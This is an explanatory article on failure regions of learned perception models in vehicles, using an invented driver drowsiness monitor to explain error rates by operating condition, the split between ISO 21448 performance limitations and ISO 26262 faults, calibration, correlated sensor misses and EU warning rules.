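# Failure regions of learned perception models under unusual operating conditions

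## What a failure region is and why learned perception models have them

A learned perception model is a program that turns sensor data into a statement about the world, such as "this eye is closed" or "there is a car ahead". A training procedure derives the model's rule from examples that people have labelled. Cars use such models to find other vehicles in camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light) and to watch the driver. Such a model can be right nearly all the time and still fail repeatedly in rain or when the driver wears a certain pair of sunglasses. Light level, rain and eyewear are operating conditions, which are describable states of the surroundings, the sensor or the person observed. A failure region is a set of operating conditions in which the model's error rate exceeds a stated limit.

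In a failure region, every part of the system works as built. The failure is therefore a performance limitation, which the standard ISO 21448 covers, rather than a hardware fault such as a dead lamp, which falls under ISO 26262. Patel, Jung and Khatun describe this division in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025).

### One image through an invented driver monitor

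Take a driver monitor that detects drowsiness from eye closure. The system is invented, and so are all its numbers.

A small camera on the steering column takes 30 images a second. LEDs beside it light the driver's face with near-infrared light, just beyond the visible range. Most real cabin cameras work similarly. According to *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026), they use short, strong flashes at 850 to 940 nanometres, timed to the shutter, to get usable images both in a pitch-dark cabin and in sunlight.

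A face detector finds the face in the image. A landmark model then places points on the corners of the eyes, the lids, the nose and the mouth. *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification* (2026) uses a model that places 468 points. The software uses these points to crop an image of each eye and passes it to the eye-state classifier, which estimates the probability that the eye is open. The monitor counts the eye as open if this probability is at least 0.5.

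A closed eye in a single image may just be a blink, so a decision step checks the last 90 images (three seconds) and sounds a warning if the eyes were classified as closed in at least 80 of them. For this monitor, a drowsiness event is an eye closure of three seconds or more. This is a simplification, because drowsiness and sleep can be defined separately. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), from the European body that rates new cars for safety, classifies three seconds of closure as sleep and one to two seconds as a microsleep, and treats drowsiness as a separate state.

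The decision step handles scattered errors well. If the classifier mistook 5% of closed eyes for open ones (an invented figure), at random and independently from image to image, the monitor would still miss only about one three-second closure in 200. But sunglasses stay on the driver's face, so a mistake they cause in one image tends to recur in the other 89.

### What training does and what test accuracy measures

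The simplest eye-state classifier has a single adjustable number, a threshold. It uses the landmarks to compute the eye aspect ratio, which is roughly the height of the lid opening divided by the width of the eye (*InCarEmo* (2026) averages two heights), and classifies the eye as closed when the ratio falls below the threshold. Training means trying thresholds on labelled images and keeping one that makes the fewest errors. A neural network has many adjustable numbers, often millions, and works directly on the pixels. It is trained on much the same principle, but nobody can read the resulting rule from its numbers as they can from a single threshold.

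To test the classifier, developers hold back some labelled images and measure its error rate on them. This is a fair estimate of the error rate in use if the images in use resemble the held-back ones, with similar people, cameras, light and eyewear in similar proportions. A test set without sunglasses, however large, cannot show how often the classifier fails on people wearing them. Performance can be much worse on images that differ from the test set. *Beyond aggregate scores* (Florez-Zela, 2026) reports that six eye-state classifiers scored 0.957 to 0.979 (1 is perfect) on held-back images from the original dataset, but 0.207 to 0.777 on a dataset recorded elsewhere. The new recording conditions cannot explain the whole drop, because the second dataset marks blinks rather than closed eyes.

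### The error rate in a condition

Write *c* for an operating condition and *e(c)* for the error rate when *c* holds. Errors run in two directions, and it pays to count them apart, as Florez-Zela does. A closed eye taken for open pushes the monitor towards a missed event; an open eye taken for closed pushes it towards a false alert. One condition can be harmless in one direction and ruinous in the other. In what follows, *e(c)* is the miss rate, the share of drowsiness events in condition *c* that bring no warning. With a limit *L*, the failure region is

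F = { c : e(c) > L }

Someone has to choose *L*, and a stricter limit makes the failure region larger. The region is specific to one version of a model, since retraining can change *e(c)* anywhere. A single missed event is not enough to establish a region, because *e(c)* is a rate.

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) look for the "suitable" conditions outside the failure region, where the probability of a hazardous error stays at or below a limit. They use these conditions to specify the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is designed to function.

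Now divide all operation into conditions that do not overlap, and let *w(c)* be the exposure, the share of operation that falls in *c*. The overall error rate is the sum of exposure times error rate:

E = Σ w(c) · e(c)

For a miss rate, exposure has to be measured as a share of drowsiness events, not driving hours. The two shares can differ a good deal. If drivers nod off more often at night, for example, night has a larger share of the events than of the hours.

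Suppose that 2% of the invented monitor's drowsiness events happen behind sunglasses that let little near-infrared light through.

| Condition (all numbers invented) | Share of events, w(c) | Miss rate, e(c) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such sunglasses | 2% | 40% | 0.80% |
| Everything else | 98% | 1% | 0.98% |
| Overall | 100% | | 1.78% |

With a limit of 5% (invented), sunglasses are a failure region, because the monitor in the table misses 80 of the 200 events behind them. The overall miss rate of 1.78% (178 of 10,000 events) doesn't show this, since a monitor that missed 1.78% of events in every condition would have the same overall rate and no failure region. If the developers halved the miss rate everywhere else, the overall rate would drop to 1.29%, but a driver who wears sunglasses on every trip would still face a miss rate of 40%.

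The weights are as open to doubt as the error rates. Salvi and colleagues compute this kind of sum for a detector of cars on the road. They group images by weather, scene, time of day and image quality, then multiply each group's share of the dataset by its rate of hazardous misses. Those shares may differ from the shares in real driving. If snow makes up 8% of the images but 1% of the driving (invented figures), the sum gives the rate of hazardous misses for the dataset, not for the road.

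### Four ways a failure region arises

Some failures occur because the sensor never recorded the information the model needs. Ordinary spectacle lenses let near-infrared light through, but some have a coating that blocks it, so the eye does not appear in the camera's image. According to *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery*, such lenses can cause "silent failure" in systems that track the pupil. Euro NCAP considers a lens's transmittance at the wavelength the camera uses, because how dark the lens looks to a person is a poor guide to how much of that light it lets through. Training on more images of such lenses cannot help a model locate the eye, because the images do not show it.

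In other cases the input contains enough information, but inputs of that kind were rare in training. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) draws this distinction: an unfamiliar input still determines the right answer, whereas a degraded one contains less information about it. The one-threshold classifier can illustrate the unfamiliar case, with invented numbers. In the training images, open eyes have ratios from 0.30 to 0.40 and closed eyes stay below 0.10. Every threshold between 0.10 and 0.30 then makes no errors, so the data give no reason to prefer one over another, and training happens to settle on 0.22. A driver whose lids open 6 millimetres over an eye 30 millimetres wide has a ratio of 0.20, so the monitor classifies her as asleep when she is wide awake, even though anyone looking at the image would see an open eye. Six millimetres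 is the lower end of the range that Euro NCAP requires a monitor to cover. Adding a handful of such drivers to the training set may not help much. If they supply one image in a thousand, getting all of them wrong lowers training accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

A model can also rely on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer, and fail when a condition removes the cue. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) repeats the stock example of a model that recognises a cow by the pasture around it. Such a model scores well as long as the test images also show cows on pasture, in extreme cases even when the cow is cut out of the picture, but it loses its cue when the cow stands on a beach. The invented monitor could similarly learn to rely on the bright dot that its own LEDs leave on an open eye, because the dot is an easy sign that the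 eye is open. Strong sunlight can hide the dot while the lids remain clearly visible.

The cues a model uses depend on its training images and network design, and are hard to predict. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* measured how much networks that outline people and seats in cabin images rely on shape rather than surface texture, on a scale from 0 to 1. One network scored 0.62 after training on real images and 0.30 after training on computer-generated ones. Another scored about the same in both cases (0.41 and 0.40).

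Finally, the correct label may be uncertain. An eye halfway through a blink is neither clearly open nor clearly closed. Suppose six of ten annotators call it closed. Then no answer can agree with more than six of them, and an error rate measured against a single label partly measures how much people disagree. Test sets often leave such images out, as Florez-Zela did with frames on which the annotators of the second dataset disagreed. That makes the labels cleaner, but the test can't measure how the classifier handles those frames.

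A drowsiness monitor can classify the driver's eyes correctly in every frame and still misjudge whether the driver is drowsy, because eye closure does not always track drowsiness. Abe (2023), in *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*, reviews the evidence on PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyes are more than 80% closed. PERCLOS is among the best-validated signs of drowsiness, but in some studies it did not respond to drowsiness, for instance in older adults and in people who were only moderately drowsy.

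One condition can cause failures in several of these ways. *SnapBench* (2026) examines about 1,000 failures of models that match photographs to objects. In some images, extreme darkness or overexposure destroyed the content. In others, the damage only made the object less distinct, and the models' answers then depended on the background. Knowing that a model fails in the dark therefore doesn't identify the cause, which determines whether more training data could help.

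### Why a model can be confident and wrong

The eye-state classifier returns a probability, so it is tempting to trust it when the number is close to 0 or 1 and to be careful around 0.5. The way the number comes about gives little support for this. Inside the classifier, the cues for "open" and "closed" add up to a score *z*, and a fixed formula turns the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

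Suppose a spectacle lens reflects the LEDs and puts a bright dot in front of a closed eye. A classifier that gives bright dots a lot of weight may produce a score of *z* = 4 (an invented value), which corresponds to a probability of *p* = 0.98 that the eye is open. This probability reflects how strongly the learned cues favor "open", not whether the training data contained similar images. The classifier can only choose between "open" and "closed", so it has no output for "cannot see".

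Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. Earlier work found that neural networks were overconfident, and more so on unfamiliar data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones and found that the newer ones were underconfident on familiar images. On altered images, confidence generally rose relative to accuracy in both groups. In the newer models, this partly cancelled the initial underconfidence, so their calibration often improved. Rescaling a model's confidence after training helped on familiar and mildly altered images, but on severely altered images, where reliable confidence is most needed, it could make calibration worse.

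Calibration is also an average, so it can hide a failure region just as the overall error rate does. If the invented monitor reported 98% confidence on every event in the table above, its calibration would look close to perfect, because it is right on 98.22% of them. But it is right on only 60% of the events with sunglasses.

### Why harmless conditions can fail together

So far *c* has stood for a single condition, but a driver can wear tinted glasses, sit far back and turn her head at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier needs 30% of the normal contrast between lid and eyeball, and that lightly tinted glasses and a seat far from the LEDs each leave 50%. Together they leave 25%, so the classifier fails, even though it would pass a test of either condition alone. The same happens when a model can use either of two cues and each condition removes one.

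The clearest measurements come from robots rather than driver monitors, so they show that the effect exists but not how large it is in a car. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), robot control models succeeded in 69.6% to 99.2% of attempts under single disturbances and in 9.2% to 12.9% under three combinations of them. Two of those combinations were pairs. Each disturbance alone caused failures in at most 30.4% of attempts, so a pair would cause failures in at most 60.8% if the effects simply added up. The pairs caused failures in at least 87%, and most of the difference must come from attempts that would have succeeded under either disturbance alone.

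Averages can also hide this. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026), also on robots, points out that some attempts fail only when two disturbances are combined, while others fail under a single disturbance but succeed under the combination. These cases can cancel out in the overall success rate, so the paper recommends comparing attempts at the same task with each disturbance alone and then with both. For the driver monitor, that would mean recording the same driver with the glasses, in the far seat, and with both, because *e(c)* for the pair cannot be calculated from the two single values.

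## Separating performance limitations from hardware faults

A driver falls asleep at dusk with her sunglasses still on. Her eyes stay closed for four seconds, and the invented monitor gives no warning. At least four things could have gone wrong:

- An infrared LED beside the camera has died, so the image is too dark to show her lids.
- A bit has flipped in the memory that holds the eye-state classifier's weights, the adjustable numbers that training has set.
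- The software has a bug. The decision step restarts its count of closed-eye images whenever the camera changes its shutter time, which happens constantly at dusk.
- Her lenses block near-infrared light, and the classifier takes the reflections on them for open eyes.

The driver can't tell these failures apart, but they need different remedies. A garage can replace the LED, a restart reloads the weights, and a software update removes the bug, but none of these fixes helps with the sunglasses.

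### Which standard covers which cause

ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It covers random hardware faults, such as a dead LED or a flipped bit, which occur in individual units at unpredictable times. It also covers systematic faults, such as a software bug, which are introduced during development and are present in every car with that software version. In each case, the monitor does not behave as its designers intended.

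The sunglasses case involves no such departure, so it falls under ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. The published standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers. It also excludes cybersecurity threats, such as an attacker deliberately flipping a bit. The draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), assigns attacks to ISO/SAE 21434 or SAE J3061.

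The bug falls under ISO 26262 even though it is not a hardware fault, so the distinction between the two standards is not one of hardware versus software.

Failing to plan for such sunglasses is arguably also a development mistake present in every car, and ISO concedes in the draft that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults. ISO distinguishes the two because they require different measures. ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that the system would be safe if it worked as intended, and ISO 21448 covers cases where that assumption fails.

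Work under ISO 26262 starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, how likely the driving situation is, and how well the driver can control the outcome. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that converts these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, where D is the highest. Most low-risk combinations receive the mark QM, for quality management, instead of a level.

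ISO 21448 describes a chain of causes instead. It starts with a functional insufficiency, which can be a gap in the specification or a performance limitation (called a "performance insufficiency" in the published standard). The insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour only when it combines with a triggering condition. That behaviour results in a hazard, which is a potential source of harm. In the example, the insufficiency is that the classifier mistakes reflections on a lens for an open eye. The triggering condition is a sleeping driver wearing lenses with such reflections. The hazardous behaviour is the missing warning, and the hazard is a moving car whose driver stays asleep.

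If the specification requires the monitor to work behind such lenses, the monitor has a performance limitation. If nobody thought of eyewear, the specification is insufficient. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) gives a driving example of such a gap. An automated car passes a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The specification did not cover hidden areas that could contain pedestrians, so the car drives too fast to stop. The triggering condition is the pedestrian in the hidden area.

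Under the draft's definition, a failure region counts as a functional insufficiency only if it leads to hazardous behaviour. Until someone has established that it can, it is only a potential insufficiency. For example, if the invented monitor missed closed eyes only in parked cars, it would have a failure region that posed little or no hazard.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 with guidance for components that contain an AI model. As Nolte and colleagues quote it, an AI model produces inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". The eye-state network fits this definition, but a threshold set by an engineer does not. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, developers who follow the guidance derive safety requirements for the AI component and link each one to dataset requirements in both directions. They also analyse model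 and data safety, monitor the system in use, and have modified systems approved again before release.

If the invented monitor had to detect closed eyes behind tinted lenses, its training and test data would have to include images with such lenses. Anyone who later found those images missing could trace the gap to the safety requirement it affects. But ISO/PAS 8800 takes the analysis of the whole vehicle as given, and Nolte and colleagues criticise the standard for offering no specific method of connecting that analysis to the AI component.

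### How faults and limitations behave

Five properties help to tell the causes apart.

| | Dead LED | Flipped bit in the weights | Software bug | Blocking sunglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the miss recur with the same recorded images? | Yes, because the images are dark | Only on that unit, until a restart | Usually | Yes, on every unit |
| Does a self-test detect the cause? | Yes, if it measures the LED's current | Yes, if it checks the memory | Rarely | No |
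| Does a constant failure rate per hour describe it? | Roughly, until wear sets in | Roughly | No | No |
| Does a new part of the same type cure it? | Yes | Yes, but so does a restart | No | No |
| Does a second unit of the same type help? | Yes | Yes | No | Very little |

In a log of missed events, a dead infrared LED in a driver monitor can look like a performance limitation at night. Sunlight contains near-infrared, so the monitor may work well all day and fail only after dark. But the misses from a dead LED all come from one car, while a performance limitation affects every car with the same model version.

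A self-test compares a part with its specification. It can measure the current through an LED, or recompute a checksum (a short number derived from the stored weights) and compare it with the original. Sunglasses on the driver change neither the current nor the checksum. A self-test also can't check whether the classifier's answers are correct, because the car has no independent record of whether the driver's eyes are closed.

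Engineers usually describe random hardware faults by a constant rate λ per hour. The probability of a failure within *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−λt). At a hypothetical rate of one failure per million hours, an LED has a 0.8% probability of failing within 8,000 hours of driving, regardless of who is driving. Misses caused by sunglasses have no comparable rate, because they depend on what the driver wears, not on how long the car has run. Engineers could calculate an average number of misses per hour for the whole fleet, but it would rise in a sunny summer and be wrong for nearly every driver.

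### Why a second camera may not help

Suppose the designers add a second camera of the same type, and the car warns the driver if either camera detects closed eyes. Each camera misses 10% of drowsiness events (an invented figure). If the misses are independent, the two cameras together miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of events.

They are rarely independent when one condition causes both. Let *p* be the miss rate of each camera and ρ the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). A variable that is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), so the covariance of two such variables is ρp(1 − p). Adding this to the result for independent misses gives

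P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.8, this is 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.082. The second camera reduces the share of missed events from 10% to 8.2%, whereas it would reduce it to 1% if the two cameras' misses were independent. When one camera misses an event, the other also misses it in 82% of cases.

A much weaker correlation can still make the calculation wrong. In the invented monitor, 2% of events occur behind blocking sunglasses, and the camera misses 40% of those and 1% of the rest. Suppose two such cameras miss events independently of each other within each condition. The proportion of all events missed by both is then 0.02 × 0.4² + 0.98 × 0.01² = 0.33%. Someone who knew only the overall miss rate of 1.78% and assumed independence would expect 0.03%, about a tenth of that. The correlation between the cameras' misses is only 0.17, and it arises entirely because the sunglasses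 affect both cameras during the same events.

Even this estimate overstates the benefit of the second camera, because the same sunglasses block light to both cameras. If both cameras always miss the same events when the driver wears sunglasses, the overall figure is 0.81%, and the second camera doesn't help that driver.

The assumption of independence is more plausible for the LEDs. If each camera has its own LED with a 0.8% probability of failing over the car's life, the probability that both fail is 0.0064%. A shared power supply or a bad production batch would raise that figure, so hardware faults can be correlated too.

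A second source helps with a performance limitation only if it depends on different conditions from the first. A camera at another angle may avoid a reflection, but it still can't image the eyes through a lens that blocks its wavelength. A signal from the steering wheel doesn't depend on the eyes, but it has its own failure regions. Warning whenever either source detects something also tends to raise the false alert rate.

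### What a flipped bit does to a network

A flipped bit is easy to mistake for a performance limitation because the software keeps running and only its outputs change. The damage depends on which bit flips. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the lowest bit changes it by about 0.00000006, which is too little to notice. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. If the weights are 8-bit signed integers, flipping the top bit shifts a weight by 128 steps on a 256-step scale.

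Experimental results are consistent with this arithmetic. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), a study of electromagnetic pulses on a commercial AI processor, cites earlier work in which a single flip in the most significant bits of the weights could make a network's output nearly random.

*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) examines what such flips can do to a moving car. It flips two bits at a time in the weights of driver-assistance networks, a pattern it treats as realistic for computer memory. Standard error-correcting memory repairs one wrong bit in a word but not two. A search first estimates mathematically which bits have the most influence. Safety rules then select moments in the drive when corruption would be dangerous. Finally, the corrupted network drives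 a simulated car, so one error can lead to the next. The hazardous outcomes include unwanted acceleration, lane departures and collisions.

The flip takes an instant, but the altered weight stays in memory and affects image after image. In the invented monitor, it would therefore defeat the decision step just as sunglasses do. Standard error-correcting memory can usually detect a double flip but can't repair it. A system that reloads its weights when the memory detects a double flip could end the corruption quickly.

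The study deliberately picks harmful bits and dangerous moments, so it shows how bad a bit flip can be but not how often a random flip causes harm. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* notes that fault rates measured on reconfigurable test chips also don't carry over directly to packaged commercial processors, where faults enter by other routes.

### How EU rules tell the driver about a failure

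EU law makes a similar division in its rules on informing the driver. Cars need a distraction warning system, which alerts a driver who looks away from the road for too long. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2023) gives the dates for this requirement as 7 July 2024 for new vehicle types and 7 July 2026 for all new vehicles. Drowsiness warnings have a separate regulation, 2021/1341, but the same camera can serve both purposes.

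The failure clauses are in Annex I, Part 1, point 3.5, of the July 2023 text, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/…* (2023). The regulation published that November, the Commission's *Reglamento Delegado (UE) 2023/2590 de la Comisión* (2023, in Spanish), matches it in substance.

When the system detects a permanent failure, it must show a constant visual warning. It must complete at least one self-check before it starts operating, and must then warn the driver of any electrically detectable failure. It must also recognise when the sensor is covered for more than a moment, at least when no light reaches it. If a failure would go undetected while the system is off, the warning must return every time the vehicle starts until someone fixes the defect.

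The failure warning is optional for a temporary, non-electrical failure. The manufacturer must tell the driver about conditions in which the system can't detect enough of the driver's facial features, but written information is sufficient. The system must not switch itself off in these conditions, although it may stop issuing distraction warnings. A driver whose sunglasses hide their eyes from the system could therefore lose the warnings without any dashboard light coming on, as long as the owner's manual mentions the limitation.

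The regulation also recognises "non-nominal" situations, in which something impairs the system but stays within limits that the manufacturer has declared. The system still has to warn in these situations, but may take up to 1.5 seconds longer. The manufacturer's documentation therefore partly determines whether sunglasses count as a non-nominal situation or a temporary failure. This documentation must also include evidence of how each limitation affects performance.

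None of these clauses quite fits the driver in the opening example. They cover cases where the system fails to detect facial features, but her monitor "detects" an open eye that isn't there. The monitor registers no failure, so only the written information could alert her to the problem.

The division may spread beyond the EU. The World Forum, a United Nations body for vehicle regulations, has adopted two regulations that build on EU ones, according to the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs. UN Regulation No. 183 on distraction warnings builds on the EU's 2023/2590 (*Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, 2025), and No. 182 on drowsiness warnings builds on 2021/1341 (*Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*).

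### Dirty lenses, ageing LEDs and misaligned cameras

A thumbprint on the camera lens breaks nothing, but it produces an image the designers didn't plan for. Its cause makes it a performance limitation, like the ice-blocked sensor mentioned in the draft of ISO 21448. The EU rules nevertheless list lasting obstruction of the sensor as a permanent failure, which makes sense for the driver, who has to act either way. But a thumbprint that only blurs the driver's eyes in the image still lets plenty of light through, so the minimum requirement may not cover it. Run-time monitors of camera degradation can detect some of these cases.

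An LED grows dimmer with age. Suppose its data sheet allows a drop to 50% of the original output (an invented limit), and this one has dimmed to 55%. As before, the classifier needs 30% of the normal contrast between lid and eyeball, and lightly tinted glasses leave 50%. The monitor therefore works through the glasses with a new LED but fails with the aged one, which leaves only 27.5% if contrast falls in proportion to output. The LED is still within its specification, so this is a performance limitation, and the designers should have allowed for it. At 45% the LED would be defective, although the misses would look the same. Tests on new cars can't reveal either case.

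A camera can also shift out of position. Abbaspour and colleagues class the gradual loss of sensor calibration as a functional insufficiency. A broken camera bracket would have the same effect on the image, but it is a physical defect. They propose checking calibration every ten minutes in a system that determines whether the car is on a suitable road. The check measures how far a known point in the image lies from where the calibration predicts it. If the distance exceeds two pixels, the system recalibrates or switches to other sensors.

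Most such cases can be decided by checking the part against its written tolerance. A part is faulty if it falls outside that tolerance, and the rest of the system has to handle any variation within it. If no tolerance was written down, the specification has a gap.

### Does AI undermine the division?

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm argue that common practice misses hazards from AI components. Their example is a system that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. On a similar road close to a motorway, the perception software wrongly places the car on the motorway, the system offers hands-off driving, and the driver accepts. The car may then leave its lane and hit another vehicle. Under ISO 26262 the case rates only QM (quality management), partly because such situations are infrequent, and the analysis makes the driver responsible for activating the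 system only where it is safe. Teams often conclude that a QM component needs no further safety analysis, but under ISO 21448 the same severity and controllability ratings require an assessment of the remaining risk.

A drowsiness monitor could escape scrutiny by similar reasoning, since staying awake is the driver's responsibility. The example is hypothetical, and Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is too high but do not measure it. They criticise using an ISO 26262 rating to decide what ISO 21448 applies to. That is a good reason to run both analyses, but it does not undermine the distinction between performance limitations and hardware faults.

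The distinction is harder to draw for a network because it has no complete specification to depart from. An engineer can point to the line of code that resets a counter at the wrong moment, but not to the weight that makes a network misread an image. Suppose a faulty script labelled 500 images of closed eyes behind sunglasses as open. The script has a bug, but the network learned exactly what the data contained, and every part of the finished monitor works as built. This is both a systematic fault in development and a performance limitation in use. The dataset analysis in ISO/PAS 8800 is useful here because engineers can use it to look for such errors without first classifying them.

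Nolte and colleagues, from TU Braunschweig and several vehicle and technology companies, argued in 2025 that people blame AI for too much. They attribute much of the difficulty to the open world, where developers can't foresee every situation. The narrow-eyed driver in the one-threshold classifier example supports this view, because a threshold an engineer picked by hand could misjudge her just as badly. Other problems do come from AI, such as networks too complex to inspect, outputs that change sharply after small input changes, and gaps in the training data. Patel and colleagues also name incomplete and biased training data as sources of performance limitations.

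Nolte and colleagues propose analysing the behaviour of the whole vehicle first, without assuming a cause. For the monitor, the safety goal could be that a driver whose eyes have been closed for three seconds gets a warning. The dead LED, the flipped bit, the bug and the sunglasses all violate it. Engineers next work through the types of failure in ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 in turn. Their case study is hypothetical too, and they call for more research to refine and validate the method. Still, the method addresses both worries fairly well, because engineers examine a cause whichever standard covers it, and the choice of standard determines only how they treat it.

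### Finding the cause of a missed event

In the example of the driver at dusk, an engineer should save the camera images, the classifier's outputs, the software version and a checksum of the weights in memory before anyone restarts the car. A restart reloads the weights and destroys the evidence of a flipped bit. The engineer should leave the lens as it is for now, because wiping it is a separate test.

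1. Replay the input. Run the saved images through the affected unit and through a known good unit with the same software. If only the affected unit misses the event, suspect its memory or processor. If both miss it, the cause lies in the images or in the shared software, and the classifier's outputs help to separate the two. Correct "closed" outputs without a warning point to the decision step, and therefore to the bug. Wrong "open" outputs point to the images or the classifier. If neither unit misses the event, the cause may have been a passing disturbance or a timing problem that the replay doesn't reproduce.

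2. Swap the unit. Wipe the lens first and repeat the test, since otherwise a new camera would also "cure" a thumbprint. Then fit a good camera with its LEDs in the same car, with the same driver, glasses and light. The driver can close her eyes on purpose while the car is parked. If the warning now comes reliably, the old unit or its connection was at fault. If the monitor still misses the event, the sunglasses and the bug remain the main suspects, along with anything the swap left in place, such as the bracket.

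3. Run the self-test on the old unit. A failed test may identify the part, for instance an LED that draws no current. A passed test proves less, because it covers only what its designers chose to measure. If the swap cured the problem and the old unit still passes, look for a loose plug or a fault that the self-test doesn't cover.

4. Vary the condition. Keep the driver, the car and the light the same, and take off the sunglasses. Then try the same sunglasses on other people and in other cars. If the misses follow the glasses, the monitor has a performance limitation. This takes repeated trials. At a miss rate of 40%, five independent trials in a row would go well in 8% of cases (0.6⁵), so a short run of successes doesn't clear the sunglasses.

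If replacing the LED brings the warnings back and so does taking off the glasses, neither result alone identifies the cause. Measuring the old LED's output against its data sheet shows whether the LED is faulty. If the output is within tolerance, the developers have to deal with the combination of an aged LED and tinted glasses, and a new LED only postpones the problem.

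## Where driver-monitoring classifiers fail

Each processing step in the hypothetical monitor uses the previous step's output and cannot check it. If the landmark model places the lid points on the driver's eyebrow, the classifier still returns "open" or "closed", and the decision step counts that answer like any other. To explain why a condition causes misses, an engineer has to find the step that failed first.

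### Darkness, sun and reflections

The hypothetical monitor lights the driver's face with near-infrared LEDs, so a dark cabin is one of its easier conditions. An ordinary camera at night has to lengthen its exposure, which blurs a moving face, or amplify a weak signal along with its noise. But the LEDs don't light every face equally. Light from a small source falls off with the square of the distance, so a face 85 centimetres from the LEDs gets half as much light as a face at 60.

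A study of train drivers gives an idea of what a camera without infrared loses in the dark. In *Graph-based Online Monitoring of Train Driver States via Facial and Skeletal Features*, Nocentini, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) filmed 20 people aged 23 to 36 at a mock driver's desk with an ordinary colour camera. They avoided infrared because they thought long exposure might harm drivers' eyes. Each person acted three states (alert, asleep and taken ill) with the lamps on, with the lamps off, and with the lamps switching every 15 seconds to imitate tunnels. A network then classified the state from points on the face, the upper body, or both. It was trained on data from 18 of the people and tested on data from the other two.

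| Light | Face only | Upper body only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps on | 77.55% | 64.44% | 80.88% |
| Lamps off | 70.82% | 65.59% | 76.47% |
| Lamps switching | 70.13% | 70.55% | 77.29% |

Guessing would score about 33%. The face-only network scored about seven percentage points lower when the lamps were off or switching, as expected if facial points are harder to find in poor light. But the body-only network scored six points higher when the lamps were switching, and there is no obvious reason why this would make posture easier to classify. Chance is a likely explanation, because the roughly 27,000 test video frames for each kind of light all come from the same two people. A difference of six or seven points might not recur with two other people.

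The software also masks some detection failures by replacing any point it can't find with the average of the last ten samples. If the face is missing from the data for a while, the network receives input showing a still face, similar to what a sleeping driver would produce.

Sunlight is harder to handle than darkness because it contains the LEDs' wavelengths. In a hypothetical image where pixel values stop at 255, the LEDs alone give the eyelid a value of 100 and the darker iris a value of 40. If direct sun adds five times as much light as the LEDs, those values should rise to 600 and 240, but the eyelid's stops at 255, so the difference between eyelid and iris shrinks from 60 to 15. A shorter exposure would restore contrast on the sunlit side of the face but leave the shaded side too dark.

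Short flashes reduce this problem. Suppose the LEDs release all their light within a tenth of the original exposure, and the shutter opens only for that long. The image keeps all the LED light but only a tenth of the sunlight. The values are now 150 and 60 on the sunlit side and 100 and 40 in the shade, and the classifier can work with both. But heat and eye safety limit the strength of the flash, so sufficiently strong sunlight still overwhelms it, especially when it shines straight into the lens.

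Moving shadows cause errors where sunlight still supplies much of the light in the image. The camera sets its exposure from earlier images, so the first image after a jump in brightness comes out too bright or too dark. One such image does not prevent a warning, because the decision step needs only 80 closed-eye labels out of 90. But at 100 km/h, a row of trees ten metres apart produces about 17 jumps in three seconds, one at each edge of each shadow. If every jump makes the classifier label a closed eye as open in one image (an invented figure), only 73 of the 90 images count as closed, and the monitor gives no warning.

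Infrared lighting causes some reflections on glasses and doesn't solve the problem of reflections in general. A spectacle lens acts as a weak mirror, and at certain angles it sends light from the LEDs straight back to the camera. A stronger flash helps against sunlight but not against these reflections, because it brightens them as much as the face. Whether a reflection covers the pupil depends on the angle, so it may do so while the driver faces the road and move off the pupil when she turns her head a few degrees.

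### Sunglasses, masks, hair and hands

Infrared-blocking sunglasses leave most of the face visible, so the face detector still succeeds. The landmark model then places the eyelid points where eyelids usually are on such a face, so the classifier labels an image of a dark lens.

A smaller obstruction can do as much harm, because the eye takes up little of the image. In a hypothetical example, an eye is 40 pixels wide and its lids are 12 pixels apart, so the eye aspect ratio is 0.30. If a strand of hair shifts the upper-lid points down by 4 pixels, the ratio falls to 0.20. This is below the threshold of 0.22 from the earlier example, so the classifier labels the open eye as closed.

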